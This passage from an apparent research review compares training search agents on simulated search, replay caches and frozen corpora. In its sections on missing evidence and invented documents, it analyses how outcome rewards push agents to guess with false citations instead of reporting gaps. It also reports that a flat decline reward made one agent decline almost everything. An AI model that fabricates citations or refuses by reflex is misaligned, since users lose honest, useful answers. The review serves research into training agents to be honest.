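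SearchGym's program creates about 3,600 fictional people, organizations and places, and a language model writes a Wikipedia-style page for each. Every question follows a chain of 1 to 12 links between these entities. The program tests each link with 15 queries and keeps it only if at least five return the right page. The agent can search for snippets or open a full page. The corpus and its 41,000 questions cost $50 to generate. The agent trains on these questions first, then for 200 more steps on real questions, using a copy of Wikipedia.

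*MTA-Agent* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used an agent with tools to write questions about images, and saved every tool call and its response in a replay cache. During training, a program compares each new call with the stored ones. It returns the response to the closest match if the similarity score exceeds 0.75, and a tool error otherwise.

Yan and colleagues trained an agent on questions about news images. Its text searches ran on a local 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and its image searches returned Google results that the team had stored in advance.

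In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 397-billion-parameter model to predict how seven kinds of environment, including search engines, respond to an agent. To train search agents, they wrote 1,000 fictional settings, each with a table of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. The simulator generates search results and pages that fit the table, and the instructions given to it can make the task harder.

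### Results against live search

All five teams tested their agents with live search tools. The table compares agents trained on each substitute with agents trained on live search.

| Substitute | Agent | Measure | Trained on substitute | Trained on live search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch, 14B simulator | Qwen2.5-3B | Exact match, seven question sets | 34.5 | 32.8 |
| MTA-Agent's replay cache | Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy, six benchmarks | 46.3 | 48.7 |
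| ProMMSearchAgent's local Wikipedia | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy, five benchmarks | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| SearchGym | Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy on GAIA, best of four attempts | 42.7 | 38.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | F1 on WideSearch | 50.3 | 45.6 |

The comparisons in the first three rows change little besides the source of the search results, and in each, the agent trained on the substitute scores within 2.5 points of the one trained on live search. None of these papers reports repeated runs for the comparison, so the small differences could be chance. ZeroSearch's result also depends on simulator size. With a 3-billion-parameter simulator, the agent scored 30.5, below the 32.8 from training with Google.

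The larger gains in the last two rows may come from differences in the training questions. SearchGym is compared with ASearcher, which another team trained on different questions. In the Qwen-AgentWorld experiment, the questions in the simulated run were about invented facts that no real search engine could find, so the live run must have used other questions.

In SearchGym, Zhang and colleagues report a relative gain of about 80% over Search-R1 and ZeroSearch on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but the comparison does not support this claim as stated. Their figures for those two agents are identical to those Sun and colleagues had published, which counted only exact matches and came from tests on Google. SearchGym's protocol instead uses a more lenient judge model and a local copy of Wikipedia.

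None of these five papers measured whether an agent's citations support its claims. The rewards depended mainly on a correct final answer, as in Search-R1. The results are good evidence that search skill carries over from simulated search or a frozen corpus to the live web, but they don't show what happens to citations.

### Reference answers that penalize reading

Zhang and colleagues blame static training data for "corrupted reward signals". The phrase refers to faulty questions and reference answers. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct audit the questions used to train Search-R1, and it found defects in 20.64% of them:

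| Defect | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The answer changes over time | 12.75% |
| The question is unclear | 4.71% |
| The reference answer is wrong | 2.82% |
| The question mixes languages | 0.36% |

One reference answer names the monkey in *The Lion King* "Kwaheri", so an agent that finds the right name, Rafiki, and cites a good page for it scores 0.

The effect of an outdated reference answer depends on the corpus. One question asks where India's economy ranks in the world, and the reference answer is "seventh", although India has since risen to fourth. A 2018 copy of Wikipedia probably agrees with the old answer, so an agent earns reward by trusting the page over its own newer memory. On the live web, the same reference answer penalizes an agent that answers from a current page. A frozen corpus from the same period as its questions can therefore encourage reliance on sources better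 than live search does.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that such defects caused one of Search-R1's training runs to collapse after about 160 steps, but this is a conjecture because they did not retrain Search-R1 on corrected questions. The training algorithm also mattered in their own tests, where the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 averaged 52.6 when trained with PPO and 39.7 when trained with GRPO.

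Newly written questions also contain errors. Human annotators checked a sample of the *MTA-Agent* data and judged 89.4% of the individual steps factually correct.

### When the corpus lacks the answer

Suppose an agent trains on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and one question asks when the Kelder Bridge closed. The reference answer is 2019, so no passage can contain it. In eight attempts, the agent guesses correctly from memory twice, guesses wrongly three times and reports that it found nothing three times.

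| What the agent does | Outcome reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "2019" from memory and cites the bridge's article | 1 | +1.73 |
| Answers "2017" from memory and cites the same article | 0 | −0.58 |
| Searches thoroughly and reports that it found no closing date | 0 | −0.58 |

If one of the eight attempts guesses correctly, training reinforces the guess and its false citation, and penalizes an honest report that the answer is missing as much as a wrong guess. If no attempt guesses correctly, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, so the honest report never scores higher than a guess. This is consistent with *EchoSpec*, which found that outcome training made an agent much less likely to abstain when the answer was missing.

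Under MedAgent-R1's gated reward, which checks citations, the guess would lose its credit because the article doesn't support it. But an agent that makes no claims gets the same faithfulness penalty as one that makes an unsupported claim, so an honest report with nothing to cite would still score no better than the guess.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their local corpus cannot answer many complex questions. Their remedy is to reward the decision to search:

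reward = 0.7 × correct answer + 0.2 × right decision about searching + 0.1 × format

The untrained model first answered each question eight times without tools. If it failed every time, searching counted as the right decision for that question. On these questions, an agent that searches gets a reward of 0.3 whether it reports finding nothing or invents a wrong answer, and a reward of 1 if it guesses correctly. The reward therefore encourages the agent to look for evidence but not to admit when it found none. Lucky guesses are rarer on these questions because the model has already failed them eight times from memory.

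The team also showed how much evidence the local corpus was missing. On 246 questions, they kept the trained agent's queries the same and changed only the source of the results. Accuracy was 64.1% with live Google results and 56.1% with the local corpus.

MTA-Agent's replay cache has a similar gap, because an unusual query returns an error even if the real web has the answer. In the team's agent design, two failed tool calls in a row end the search, and the agent must give a final answer. If training followed the same rule, two unusual queries in a row would have pushed the agent to answer without evidence.

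SearchGym avoids the problem by discarding links that its search engine can't find. Its facts are fictional, so the model can't answer from memory, but it can still guess. In one test, ASearcher and the commercial model Kimi K2 gave up on a chain of unfamiliar names and guessed that the language in question was English. Every SearchGym question has an answer in the corpus, so "I found nothing" is never the right response and the agent gets no practice giving it.

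A frozen corpus would allow a more direct solution, which none of the five teams tried. Developers could delete the passages that answer some of the questions and reward the agent for reporting a gap only on those questions. The restriction would be necessary because Zhang, Fan and colleagues found that a small flat reward for declining led an agent to decline almost everything.

### Snippets that withhold the answer

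Zuo and colleagues instructed their simulator to "tease information without fully answering" in search snippets, so the agent had to open pages to get the details. They compared this agent with one trained from the same starting model on a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, both agents cut their searches from about 5 to about 3.5 per attempt, but the number of pages read per attempt rose from 2.5 to 4.0 with the simulator and fell from 2.5 to 1.5 with live search. The team explains that real snippets often contain enough to answer the question, so the agent trained on live search learned to skip the page.

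SearchGym's comparison supports the same conclusion. Its agent opened 0.90 pages per question on live benchmarks, against 0.07 for the version of ASearcher trained on the live web. Letting the agent choose which pages to open also improved accuracy. A version trained without that ability scored 35.9 on GAIA, compared with 42.7 for the full agent.

A snippet about the Kelder Bridge might read "inspectors found corrosion in the main cables", while the full page says that they suspected it in one cable. An agent that reads only the snippet will overstate the finding, and a judge that checks the claim against the retrieved text will accept it. Opening the page gives both the agent and the judge the caveat. Neither team measured whether the agents that read more pages also reported their findings more accurately. ZeroSearch can't teach agents to open pages, because its documents are about 30 words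 long and have no full page behind them.

### Invented documents as evidence

A simulated search engine can return false documents that look like evidence. Sun and colleagues give an example for the question of who came second in the 2018 Tour de France. One of the "useful" documents correctly names Tom Dumoulin, but it also lists Geraint Thomas, who won the race, as third. If an agent wrote that Thomas came third and cited this document, the citation would pass checks that the document was among its search results and that it supports the claim, even though the claim is false.

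The simulator's prompt contains the reference answer, which can make this worse. ZeroSearch trains on questions from the same two datasets that Zhang and colleagues audited. If the prompt gives "Kwaheri" as the monkey's name, the simulator will probably write documents that agree, so the faulty answer no longer conflicts with the evidence. An agent that trusts those documents scores 1, while one that answers "Rafiki" from memory scores 0. Training this way rewards relying on sources, but only where search results always confirm the expected answer.

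A simulator also writes its documents in response to the query, so the query's wording can shape the evidence. An agent that searches for "Kelder Bridge flood damage" might receive a report of damage that it would never have found in a real collection. None of the five papers measured how often this happens.

Zuo and colleagues warn that an agent trained on simulated search may absorb convincing falsehoods from the results and repeat them as fact after training. Like Search-R1, ZeroSearch does not train the agent to reproduce the returned documents, which reduces this risk. But it does train the agent on its own reasoning and answers, which may repeat the falsehoods.

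Qwen-AgentWorld makes the whole simulated world fictional so that its facts don't contradict real ones. The separation is incomplete, since one setting ranks smartphones in 2029 under real brand names with invented model numbers.

Current models still can't simulate real search accurately. In the team's own benchmark, which compares simulated responses with real ones, the best model scored 37.8 out of 100 on search, the lowest of the seven environments.

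Training a simulator for longer can make its invented sources more convincing without making them real. After 100 training steps, the Qwen-AgentWorld simulator produced an IMDb address with a made-up film number. By step 200, the number had changed. The team considers the later results more realistic but does not report that the new address leads to the right film. An agent trained on such results could learn to cite addresses that don't open.

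### Exact checks in a frozen corpus

A frozen corpus keeps every document the same between search and grading, so checks on identifiers and search logs are exact and the grader doesn't have to fetch any page again. If a judge changes its verdict on a claim, the cause can't be a change in the source.

A synthetic corpus like SearchGym's could go further and allow citation precision and recall to be computed without a judge model. The program that builds each question already has a record of which pages state each link in its chain, such as from a bridge to its architect, then to the architect's birthplace and that city's country. A link may appear on the pages at both of its ends, so the program would have to accept either. This method would not catch overstatement in the surrounding prose, which a language model wrote with invented details. SearchGym's reward uses none of this and depends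 only on how many words the final answer shares with the reference.

The *HERALD* training runs come closest to providing the missing measurement, because they used a fixed document collection and measured both accuracy and citation precision. Liu, Cui and colleagues tested the agents on new questions from the same benchmarks, not on the live web, so the gain in precision may not carry over to pages that change, disappear or contradict each other.
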